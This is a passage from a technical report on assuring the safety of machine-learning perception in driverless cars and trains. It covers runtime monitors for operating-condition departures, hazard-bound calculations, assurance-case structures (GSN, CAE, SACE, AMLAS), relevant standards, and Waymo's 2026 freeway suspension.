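| Any two of three | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | One in 8,300 hours |
| All three | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | One in 12.5 million hours |

Only the first rule, which the study uses, meets the target of 10⁻⁷. A majority vote would nearly eliminate false stops in this example but would miss obstacles more than six times as often as the target allows. The study does not estimate how often its trains would stop without reason. False alarms may also be correlated. If one module misclassifies a plastic bag as a rock, all three may do so, and a majority vote would then prevent fewer false stops than the table suggests.

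Nagao and Machida's results show the same trade-off. When they kept every object that any detector reported, mean average precision rose from 0.522 with one detector to 0.588 with four, then fell to 0.563 with five. The best single detector also scored 0.588, so adding detectors reduced the errors they all shared without improving on the best detector's overall score.

Unlike a train, which can usually stop safely on an open line, a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Werling and colleagues therefore describe a 2-out-of-3 vote between camera, lidar and radar, so that one sensor's miss or false detection does not determine what the car does. In their example, one sensor misses a pedestrian in none of 1,000 encounters, another in one and the third in two. If the sensors are independent, the vote fails with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting that figure by testing the car as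 a whole would take about 100 times as many encounters. Without assuming independence, 1,000 encounters in which no two sensors failed together would show only that the vote fails in fewer than 0.3% of cases. They use independence only for a first estimate, and then model causes that affect several parts of the system, such as rain.

Stopping a train also creates a safety risk that the hazard rate leaves out. In Hunter, McDermid and Burton's *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025), a union safety representative said that people who cannot take the train will drive instead, which increases the overall risk that day. The same could apply to freight that moves to trucks because driverless trains keep stopping. One interview cannot show how large this effect is, but a railway that limits only missed obstacles gives designers no reason to avoid this added risk.

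## Detecting at run time that the conditions no longer hold

A hazard bound holds only inside the ODC, so the vehicle needs a runtime monitor to detect when it has left. For example, fog that blinds several cameras at once does less harm if the vehicle notices the fog and stops. China's GB/T 44721-2024, *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), requires a driving system to continuously identify whether it is within its ODC and to respond reasonably when the conditions have failed or are about to fail. The clause on identification does not limit how often the system may be wrong, so engineers have to work out how reliable the monitor needs to be.

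### What a monitor can watch

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they observe. A condition monitor measures conditions such as rain, light, speed or location and compares them with the written limits. An out-of-distribution detector flags sensor input that looks unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values or output for signs of error, such as low confidence or an object that repeatedly appears and disappears.

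They built one of each for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The condition monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against a permitted approach path. The out-of-distribution detector measured each image's brightness, saturation, randomness and number of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme for the training data. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the network's internal values for a detection with the range that correct detections produced in training.

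A condition monitor cannot detect changes that its sensors do not measure. Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness to 2,212 test images but left the recorded flight data unchanged, so a monitor that checked only position and angle could not detect the difference. A visibility sensor would help with the fog, but the specified limits may also be the wrong ones. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that the conditions that are hard for people, such as rain and fog, are not necessarily the ones that are hard for a network. They show a photograph in which a detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, an error that no weather sensor could predict. They propose probing the network to find its real limits and building monitors for those, but are unsure how feasible this is.

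Out-of-distribution detectors have different gaps. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that an unfamiliar object may be hard to distinguish from familiar ones because it shares their texture or shape. A familiar input can also cause an error that comparison with the training data would not reveal, for example if the data included a traffic sign that the network failed to learn. These detectors also raise alarms about harmless novelty. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may report high uncertainty under a black ceiling, although the colour does not affect whether it will hit anything.

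Monitors that rely on the network's own uncertainty fail when the network is confident and wrong, which is common. More basically, a monitor that examines each detected object cannot flag a failure to detect the stopped car in the running example, because it has nothing to examine when the detector reports an empty road.

Because monitors miss different failures, designers often combine them. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), for example, pairs a vote between several perception pipelines with a detector for unknown objects. Both checks could still miss a grey car in spray if no pipeline detected it and the scene looked like an ordinary wet road.

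### A bound that includes unnoticed departures

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put the monitor's error rate into the same calculation as the component's. Let *h* be the probability of a hazardous failure inside the conditions, *h*ₒ the probability outside them, and *q* the probability of being outside. Then

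P(hazard) = *h*(1 − *q*) + *h*ₒ*q*.

Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the conditions, so Kläs and colleagues set *h*ₒ to 1. If the monitor notices a fraction *d* of departures and the system then responds safely, only the unnoticed ones remain:

P(hazard) ≤ *h*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *d*).

Their example is a component that recognises stop signs in Germany and may fail on at most 0.2% of them. They estimate that it is outside its conditions 0.05% of the time, perhaps because the car has crossed into France or the signs have been redesigned. Without a monitor, these departures use up a quarter of the allowance and leave 0.15% for failures inside the conditions. If half the departures are border crossings and satellite positioning detects 99% of those, *d* is 0.495 and the allowance for failures inside the conditions rises to about 0.17%.

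The component can also flag some of its own failures. In the example, it flags 85 of about 200 failures in a test, or 42.5%. To account for sampling error at 99.99% confidence, Kläs and colleagues credit it with flagging 30% of failures, which raises the allowance to 0.25%.

Kläs and colleagues give no credit to learned out-of-distribution detectors, though they still recommend them as a last line of defence. Engineers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on ordinary data, but measuring how often it detects a departure from the operating conditions would require a representative sample of departures. Giving no credit seems right for unforeseen departures but too strict for those engineers can name in advance, such as fog, because they can collect foggy images and measure how often the detector flags them.

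In the running example, undetected departures from the ODC can easily account for most of the hazard probability. The detector may cause a hazard in at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ of approaches to a stopped car. Suppose its hazard probability inside the ODC is 2 × 10⁻⁸, visibility is below the 210-metre limit in one approach in 1,000, and the monitor detects 99% of these departures. The second term is 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, which is 250 times the limit and 500 times the first term. Eliminating hazards inside the ODC would lower the total by only 0.2%.

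Bringing the second term down to 2 × 10⁻⁸ would require a monitor that misses at most one departure in 50,000. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this would take about 150,000 independent departures, all detected. Reducing *q* may be easier. If the operator kept the vehicle parked whenever fog was forecast, and this removed 99% of the foggy approaches, the monitor could miss one departure in 500, and demonstrating that would take about 1,500 such departures. However, the remaining fog would be what forecasters had failed to predict, and it might also be patchier and harder for a sensor to detect.

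### The time it takes to stop

The formula counts a departure as harmless once the monitor detects it, even though the vehicle is still moving. Under GB/T 44721, a system that relies on a driver to take over must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to intervene before it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a standstill. If the event that requires the takeover is known in advance, the system must ask early enough to stop the vehicle before the event occurs. In situations where the driver would not have enough time to take over, which the manufacturer must declare in advance, the system must begin the manoeuvre at once.

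Suppose the car in the running example meets fog once in 500 hours, for half an hour each time, which matches the share of one in 1,000. The monitor takes 5 seconds to confirm the fog, the system waits 10 seconds for the driver, and braking gently from 15 m/s takes another 15. The car then spends 30 seconds outside its ODC after each departure that it notices, or 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ of its driving time. If stopped cars are as common in those seconds as at other times, the terms are:

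| Situation | Probability of a hazard per approach |
|---|---|
| Inside the ODC | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Outside and unnoticed | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Outside, noticed and not yet stopped | 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ |

The delay contributes more than the unnoticed departures. Even a monitor that noticed every departure immediately would leave the total far above the limit.

The assumption that failure is certain outside the ODC is too pessimistic just beyond the boundary. When visibility is 150 metres, a stopped car keeps a fifth of its contrast at 80 metres, and full braking takes only 14 metres. Engineers can therefore test a band just outside the ODC and give it a separate failure rate. To keep the delay's contribution to 10⁻⁸, the detector must fail in no more than 6 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches in the band. About 5,000 approaches without a failure would show this.

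This works only if the fog thickens slowly enough for the car to stop while still in the band. A car that drives into a fog bank may cross the band in seconds, so it should start slowing before the driver responds. GB/T 44721 generally forbids the system to stop the vehicle while waiting for the driver, but that clause does not forbid slowing down. The monitor's computing time also adds to the delay. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on out-of-distribution detection report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

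Ryan and McDermid ask whether a brief departure from the operating conditions might be tolerable. For the stopped car, the hazardous error pattern includes at least 19 missed frames, so one second of glare cannot cause a collision if the detector misses fewer than nine other frames during the approach.

### Missed departures and needless stops

A monitor with a stricter threshold misses fewer departures but stops the vehicle unnecessarily more often. Suppose the visibility limit is 210 metres and the sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 metres. If the car stops whenever the reading falls below 210 metres, the monitor will miss half of the departures that only just cross the limit. Raising the threshold to 292 metres reduces that to about one in 50,000, but the car will then usually stop when visibility is 250 metres, where it could have driven safely. No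 threshold helps if ice on the sensor makes it report clear air. If that happens in one departure in 1,000, the monitor will miss at least that proportion.

Dario and colleagues measure both sides of this trade-off. Safety gain is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor correctly rejects, and residual hazard is the proportion that it wrongly accepts. Availability cost is the proportion of safe images that it rejects. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects even 1% of frames raises 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring 30 rejections in a row would remove most isolated alarms, but it would add three seconds to the delay and would not prevent false alarms when something unusual but harmless stays in view.

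Ünal, Dierend and colleagues point out in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) that a needless stop in dense traffic is itself a hazard. If the car stopped needlessly once in 100 hours and one in 100,000 of those stops led to a severe injury, the rate would be 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour. That is ten times the rate the developers in the running example accept from failing to brake for stopped cars.

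Ünal and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, could monitor conditions without special training. They showed the models ten photographs of each of 232 conditions and road features, and the best model recognised 73%. They judged this too low for use on board but good enough for checking routes in advance. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result is weak evidence of what is possible now.

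On a second dataset, of more common street features, Gemini found 97.7% of the features, and 71% of its reports were correct. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 82% of its reports were correct. Ünal and colleagues preferred GPT-4o for its balance between finding features and avoiding false reports. That balance doesn't by itself justify choosing GPT-4o for a safety monitor, because it missed more than three times as many features, and missing a departure from the operating conditions may be much more dangerous than stopping needlessly. Hodge and colleagues similarly warn against treating the two errors as equal, but add that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

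### A Bayesian network for valet parking

A fixed limit treats conditions just inside it the same as conditions far inside it. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun (2022) simulated driving software in 27 combinations of weather and daylight, and accepted those in which the software violated its safety requirements less than 5% of the time. Sun notes that this static boundary could cause more false alarms, and suggests using a table of probabilities for different conditions instead.

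Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, developed this idea for a car that parks itself. The car must not hit a pedestrian unless it is already stationary. Their method has five steps:

1. **Hazard analysis.** They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They list the events that lead to it and follow from it, and the conditions that affect each event. Rain, fog and sun angle affect detection, for example, and a wet surface affects braking.
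2. **Fault tree.** They break the hazard down into its causes, joined by AND and OR gates, until each cause depends on conditions that the car can measure.
3. **Limits.** They divide each condition into ranges, such as five grades of fog, and refine the limits by fitting decision rules to simulated drives.
4. **Bayesian network.** Each event in the fault tree becomes a variable in a network, with a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Further variables represent the completeness of the training data, the adequacy of the tests and the detector's own uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, they run the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and see how much its output varies.
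5. **Live observations.** While the car drives, its software enters the current weather, road type and speed into the network. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability distribution over how well the detector is likely to perform.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the detector performs adequately with probability 0.95 in rain and 0.70 in fog, and the sensors indicate an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of fog. The expected performance is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With the distribution, the car could slow down either because the average is low or because the spread is wide and the weather might be worse than it appears.

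Experts first estimate the probabilities by drawing on the hazard analysis, and engineers can later refine them with data from simulation or operation. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the network in the CARLA driving simulator while a script changed the weather, and it produced confidence values during the drive. This shows that the calculation can run during a drive, but they did not report whether low values predicted detection failures or whether using the values prevented collisions.

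Data completeness, one of the inputs, also needs work. It is measured as the share of samples that show a relevant scenario, so a thousand nearly identical scenes would score as complete. The published decision rules, another input, contradict each other. At 60 km/h without rain, in the same light and visibility, one rule puts the car outside its ODD and another puts it inside. The network may help the car decide when to slow down, but engineers should not use its output as *h* or *d* in a hazard bound until someone checks the network against measured failures.

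### When a second check makes a train less safe

Adding a check can also do harm. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a train that used a neural network to read the signals in a shunting yard. The network often reported stop signals that did not exist, so they tried two checks. One ignored detections where a map showed no signal, and stopped the train if the network detected no signal where the map showed one. The other used conventional image processing to look for the expected features of a signal in each detection, and rejected detections that lacked them.

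They ran 500 simulations of each combination:

| Checks in use | Safe runs | Average distance (units) | Correct detections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 6.4 | None |
| Image check only | 63.2% | 221.2 | 2,335 |
| Map only | 82.8% | 247.8 | 9,155 |
| Map and image check | 63.0% | 216.8 | 2,094 |

With neither check, the train was safe only because it stopped at the first false signal and went no further. With the map check alone, it could keep moving, and 17.2% of runs became dangerous. Adding the image check eliminated false detections but more than doubled the share of dangerous runs, to 37.0%. With 500 runs of each, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

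The image check had rejected correct detections. In the dangerous cases, the network first recognised a signal that allowed the train to proceed. When the signal changed to stop, the network recognised the change, but the image check rejected the detection. The map no longer kept the train from proceeding because the network had already detected a signal there, so the train ran past the stop signal. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the image check, 80.4% of runs were safe, close to the result with the map alone.

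The absolute figures are weak evidence about real trains, because the simulation picked a random image at each step and signals could change far more often than in a normal yard. But any system that discards outputs its monitor rejects could make the same mistake. The model by Kläs and colleagues counts a flagged failure in the system's favour because it assumes that the system then responds safely. In the simulation, the train carried on as if the signal had not changed. It could instead have stopped whenever the image check rejected a detection at a known signal, but it would then also have stopped at some signals that allowed it to proceed.

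## How the specification enters the assurance case

An assessor who has to approve an automated vehicle usually cannot repeat the developers' analysis or tests, so the developers present their work as an assurance case, which links each safety claim to its reasoning and evidence. The operating conditions, the tolerable hazard rate and the calculated bound each belong in a particular place in the case, because a misplaced condition or assumption can hide what a claim depends on.

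### Claims, context and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 departures from the ODC". Evidence is a factual record, such as a test report. An argument step explains why evidence or narrower claims justify a broader claim.

Context and assumptions are easy to mix up. Context sets the scope of a claim. If visibility of at least 210 metres is context, the claim does not apply when fog reduces visibility below that. An assumption is a statement that the developers accept without supporting it. If they assume that the car meets two stopped cars an hour but it actually meets five, the claim still applies but may be false.

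Two notations are common in assurance cases. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagrams show claims as goals, argument steps as strategies and evidence as solutions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses GSN for learned components. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the other notation, Claims, Argument, Evidence (CAE), in templates they wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their version has five kinds of argument step: making a claim more precise, replacing it with an equivalent one, dividing it into parts, calculating it, and supporting it directly with evidence. Each step needs a side claim that explains why the step is valid.

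### An argument for the stopped car

In the running example, the top claim might be that the car fails to brake for a stopped car at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour, from the moment it starts driving itself until it stops or a driver takes over. That period includes the seconds after the car leaves its ODC. The context is the written ODC and the exact versions of the detector, tracker, planning software and brakes. The developers assume that the car meets two stopped cars an hour and that its operator keeps it parked when fog is forecast.

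The argument step adds up the ways in which the car could fail to brake, as ISCaP does for hazards and Kläs and colleagues do for departures from the operating conditions. With illustrative figures, and counting only departures caused by fog, the supporting claims are:

| Cause of the failure to brake | Highest probability per approach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 19 misses inside the ODC | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | Miss rates in each condition, and recordings of whole approaches that show how misses group together |
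| Unnoticed departure from the ODC | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Journey records showing one approach in 100,000 in fog, and 3,000 test departures, all noticed |
| Noticed departure, car not yet stopped | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | The same journey records, and 3,000 approaches just beyond the visibility limit, with no failure |
| Planning software, brakes and other causes | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Conventional analysis of faults |
| Total | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | |

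At two approaches an hour, the total is 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, just within the limit. The calculation would no longer support the top claim if the car approached more than about 2.2 stopped cars an hour. The developers could turn the assumed rate into a supported claim by counting stopped cars in recorded journeys.

The argument uses all five kinds of CAE step. It makes "safe" more precise by stating a rate, divides the claim by cause, calculates the total, and uses the test results as direct evidence. The fifth step is in the first row, which replaces failures to brake with a pattern of 19 misses. This replacement relies on a side claim that the pattern contains every dangerous sequence, which is true only for the stopping gap, brakes and tracker that the engineers used to derive it.

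### The operating context in SACE

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give a general structure for the upper part of such an argument. Their top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide it into one claim about operation inside a defined context and another about operation outside it. In the running example, the two rows on fog would come under the second claim. In SACE's seventh stage, developers address such conditions by showing that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and keeps risk low beyond it.

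The first stage starts from a description of the system's purpose and produces three documents. One lists what the system can do by itself. Another is what SACE calls the operational domain model, a more general term for an ODD. The third describes the operating scenarios, such as an approach to a stopped car. Developers then have to argue that the domain model includes every feature that could affect safety, at a suitable level of detail, and that they have found all the relevant scenarios.

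The level of detail matters because sensors have different weaknesses. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an office robot's model should specify what doors are made of, since lidar may not detect a translucent one. A model for a shuttle bus should distinguish children from adults. For the stopped car, "vehicle" may be too coarse if the detector struggles with trailers or dark paint. But every extra distinction multiplies the combinations developers must analyse.

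SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input and does not produce a tolerable hazard rate itself. It marks the definition with an assurance claim point, where developers attach a separate argument for confidence in that part of the case. The operating context and the list of hazardous scenarios also have claim points, so an assessor can question the 210-metre visibility limit without revisiting the whole hazard probability calculation.

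### From requirements to deployment in AMLAS

SACE leaves individual learned components to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the six-stage process that Paterson and colleagues describe. After a first stage that sets the scope, four of the stages use the specification most directly:

| Stage | What it takes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Safety requirements on the component, description of the environment | Measurable requirements on performance and on robustness to changing conditions |
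| Data | Those requirements | Separate data for development, internal testing and verification |
| Verification | Trained model, requirements, verification data | Test results, sometimes proofs, and a justification of the data |
| Deployment | Verified model, assumptions about hardware and inputs | Integration tests and plans for monitoring |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the process with a stop sign detector. It must correctly detect a sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They suggest deriving such figures from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and the number of signs the vehicle will meet. But the 95% figure alone does not limit how many signs the vehicle misses, because the frames with missed detections could all involve the same few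 signs.

The requirements stage translates these figures into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the detector must maintain across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The translation needs its own justification, because a combined score can stay above 0.90 while one of the three original requirements is not met. The ranges for rain and fog also use words such as "low" and "high", which a real specification would have to replace with measurements.

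The data stage then requires samples for every viable combination of these features. The listed values give up to 1,728 combinations. In the example, the developers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They also balance the data to make each type of sign equally common, so the average error on this data is not the error rate on the road.

Verification data deliberately over-represent difficult cases, and a team independent of the developers should control the data. In an illustrative test, the detector's score falls below 0.90 once an artificial fog setting passes 0.5. The developers can use this result only if they show that fog never gets that dense in normal operation. For the stopped car, they would have to convert the fog setting into a visibility distance and compare that distance with the 210-metre limit.

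Deployment can degrade a verified model. The example vehicle's processor requires a lighter software library, which stores the network's weights less precisely, so the developers repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's hardware. They also record their assumptions about future inputs, and monitoring must detect when those assumptions no longer hold.

### Searching for defeaters

SACE and AMLAS provide patterns for the claims a case should contain, but a team can complete such a pattern and still overlook the reason its system is dangerous. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues draw on a method called Assurance 2.0, in which developers look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it.

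A recording in which the car's monitor fails to detect dense fog would rebut a claim that it detects every departure from the ODC. The possibility that annotators and the detector miss the same dark cars would undercut the measured miss rate without showing that it is wrong. The developers could resolve this doubt by relabelling a random sample using another sensor, and they would add this work to the case as a new claim with its own evidence. If they could not resolve it, they would have to weaken the top claim or narrow the ODC.

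Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters, and they suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute a claim. The search for defeaters has no natural end, so it cannot show that a case is complete. It still usefully supplements a fixed pattern, because someone trying to refute the stopped-car argument is more likely to ask about dark cars than someone filling in a box marked "data accuracy". Developers can combine the two methods by recording the answers at SACE's claim points.

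### What the standards ask for

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. Under it, developers derive requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's safety requirements, define the inputs for which they hold, and argue that the remaining risk from AI errors is acceptable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes the specification as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

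That paper also shows how an ODD can depend on the component it is meant to protect. Perception software checks the lane markings and road layout before a hands-off driving function switches on. If it wrongly judges that the car is inside the ODD, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering. The paper's ISO 26262 analysis assigned no special integrity level to this error, because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still required the residual risk to be assessed, since the error could cause severe injury. The paper's remedy is to check the ODD with diverse sensors.

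UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires an assurance case for the complete autonomous product. The case must define the ODD, cover departures from it, and include measurements during operation that would reveal a false claim. UL 4600 sets no limit on acceptable residual risk, so developers have to justify their own.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole system from the ODD of the learned part, and applicants have to trace one to the other. If the residual risk is still too high after meeting the other objectives, they must add a further layer of protection. The guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviation already has tolerable failure rates for whole systems.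 On large aeroplanes, for example, a catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

### A single probability in the top claim

The sum for the stopped car is valid only if its assumptions hold. Suppose the developers are 99% sure that the detector has no blind spot for a particular kind of car. If they are wrong, one stopped car in 1,000 is of that kind, and the vehicle will not brake for it. Taking this doubt into account, the probability of a failure in the next approach is

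0.99 × 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about 200 times the 5 × 10⁻⁸ that the tolerable hazard rate allows. To stay within that allowance, the developers would have to reduce their doubt from 1% to about one in 200,000. No realistic amount of evidence could support such certainty about an assumption.

This result supports quantification because it shows that testing more ordinary frames would barely reduce the risk, whereas looking for a blind spot could. Quantification also makes failure visible. The published bound for the lidar detector was about 2,500 times the limit in the running example, which the phrase "sufficiently safe" would not have revealed.

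The case against quantification is that nobody measured the 1%. An assessor who preferred 0.1% would lower the result tenfold with no new evidence, and a developer with a target to meet has an incentive to choose the smaller figure. The probability can also be the same for a vehicle that is known to fail in one approach in 100,000, and so needs a better design, and for one that almost certainly meets its target but needs more investigation because it has a small chance of a serious undiscovered flaw.

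Hawkins and colleagues add that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional one, so passing a numerical comparison may not settle whether the system is safe enough. This objection concerns how developers choose the tolerable rate, and would remain even if they could measure the hazard rate perfectly.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a pattern that separates the bound from doubts about it. It starts with a claim and its statistical confidence, lists the assumptions that could be wrong, and then combines that confidence with the doubts about the assumptions. They call the rules for this last step "very much a research topic". In practice, engineers often address the doubts one by one until they judge that none is significant, and then describe their confidence only as "adequate".

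Developers can add their doubt about a test's assumptions to the statistical doubt in its result. If the test gives 95% confidence in a bound and they have 10% doubt about its assumptions, they can claim at least 85% confidence overall. This has limited benefit because the figure doesn't indicate how dangerous the vehicle would be if the bound were wrong.

A more informative case would include the conditional bound and, for each assumption, the hazard rate that would result if it were false. For the stopped car, the developers would claim at most 9 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour under the listed assumptions, and report that the blind spot would raise the rate to about 2 × 10⁻³. They could then rank the assumptions by their consequences without inventing a probability for each, and see which ones a modest test would check. A flaw that caused 2 × 10⁻³ failures per hour would appear with 95% probability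 within 1,500 hours of supervised driving. A blind spot for one car in 100,000 would take 150,000 hours to find with the same probability, so the developers would still need some judgement about deployment.

### Revising the case

Separating the context, assumptions and evidence helps developers find which parts of a case a change affects. Retraining the detector does not change the ODC or the tolerable rate, but developers have to replace the old test results or show that the new version is no worse. A monitor that examines the network's internal values also needs new tests, because retraining changes those values. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage, including its integration tests, to every update.

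Moving to a new area first changes the context and the assumptions. A Waymo map shows the larger ODD in Northern California that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. Such an extension requires new traffic and weather figures, and evidence that the old error rates still apply. In the running example, an area with three stopped cars an hour would raise the hazard rate to 1.35 × 10⁻⁷ and make the top claim false, even if the detector performed as before.

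Context can also change within hours. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary exclusion areas during public safety incidents, which automated vehicles may not enter and must leave if already inside. A vehicle can comply only if its operator can update the ODC while the vehicle is on the road.

A field incident may be weak evidence against a claimed failure rate but strong evidence against an assumption. If the stopped-car fleet had one failure to brake in a million hours, this would not refute a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, because a fleet with that rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in that time. But if engineers then found that the detector had missed the car in every frame, they would have evidence against the assumption that misses are scattered. An incident can also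 reveal a hazard that nobody had listed. Paterson and colleagues report that developers of a prostate cancer system reopened their hazard analysis after deployment, when they found that the system could diagnose cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

In November 2026, the California DMV removed freeways from the conditions in which Waymo may operate driverless cars, with effect from 11 November. It did so after what it called "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. One car had also appeared to try to bypass a police traffic break. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its service on city streets continued.

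Waymo had already restricted freeway driving twice that spring. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the report, this happened because the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo updated the software to improve recognition and priorities, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

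*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In an assurance case, these incidents would rebut any claim that the June update had solved the problem. Waymo could not use its favourable crash record to counter them, because its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy, and its interim remedy was to keep its cars off freeways.

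Removing freeways from the ODC eliminates the danger there whether the cause is perception, planning or both, and the car needs only a map to stay off them. A narrower exclusion, such as "no freeways with construction zones", would preserve more of the service, but the car would have to know about each zone before reaching it. Road agencies can supply the locations of planned closures. For unexpected ones, the car would have to rely on its own perception, which may be part of the problem.

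Reopening the freeways, by contrast, requires evidence that addresses the cause of the incidents. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and respond to them. If the cars failed to recognise the closures, Waymo needs better detection results for cones and signs in the relevant light and traffic. If they recognised the closures but gave priority to another hazard, Waymo needs to test the planning software in those situations.

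Another Waymo recall shows why detection results alone may not be enough. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Detecting every flood would not have corrected this defect. NHTSA noted that Waymo's interim remedy was again to narrow the operating conditions, this time with stricter weather limits.
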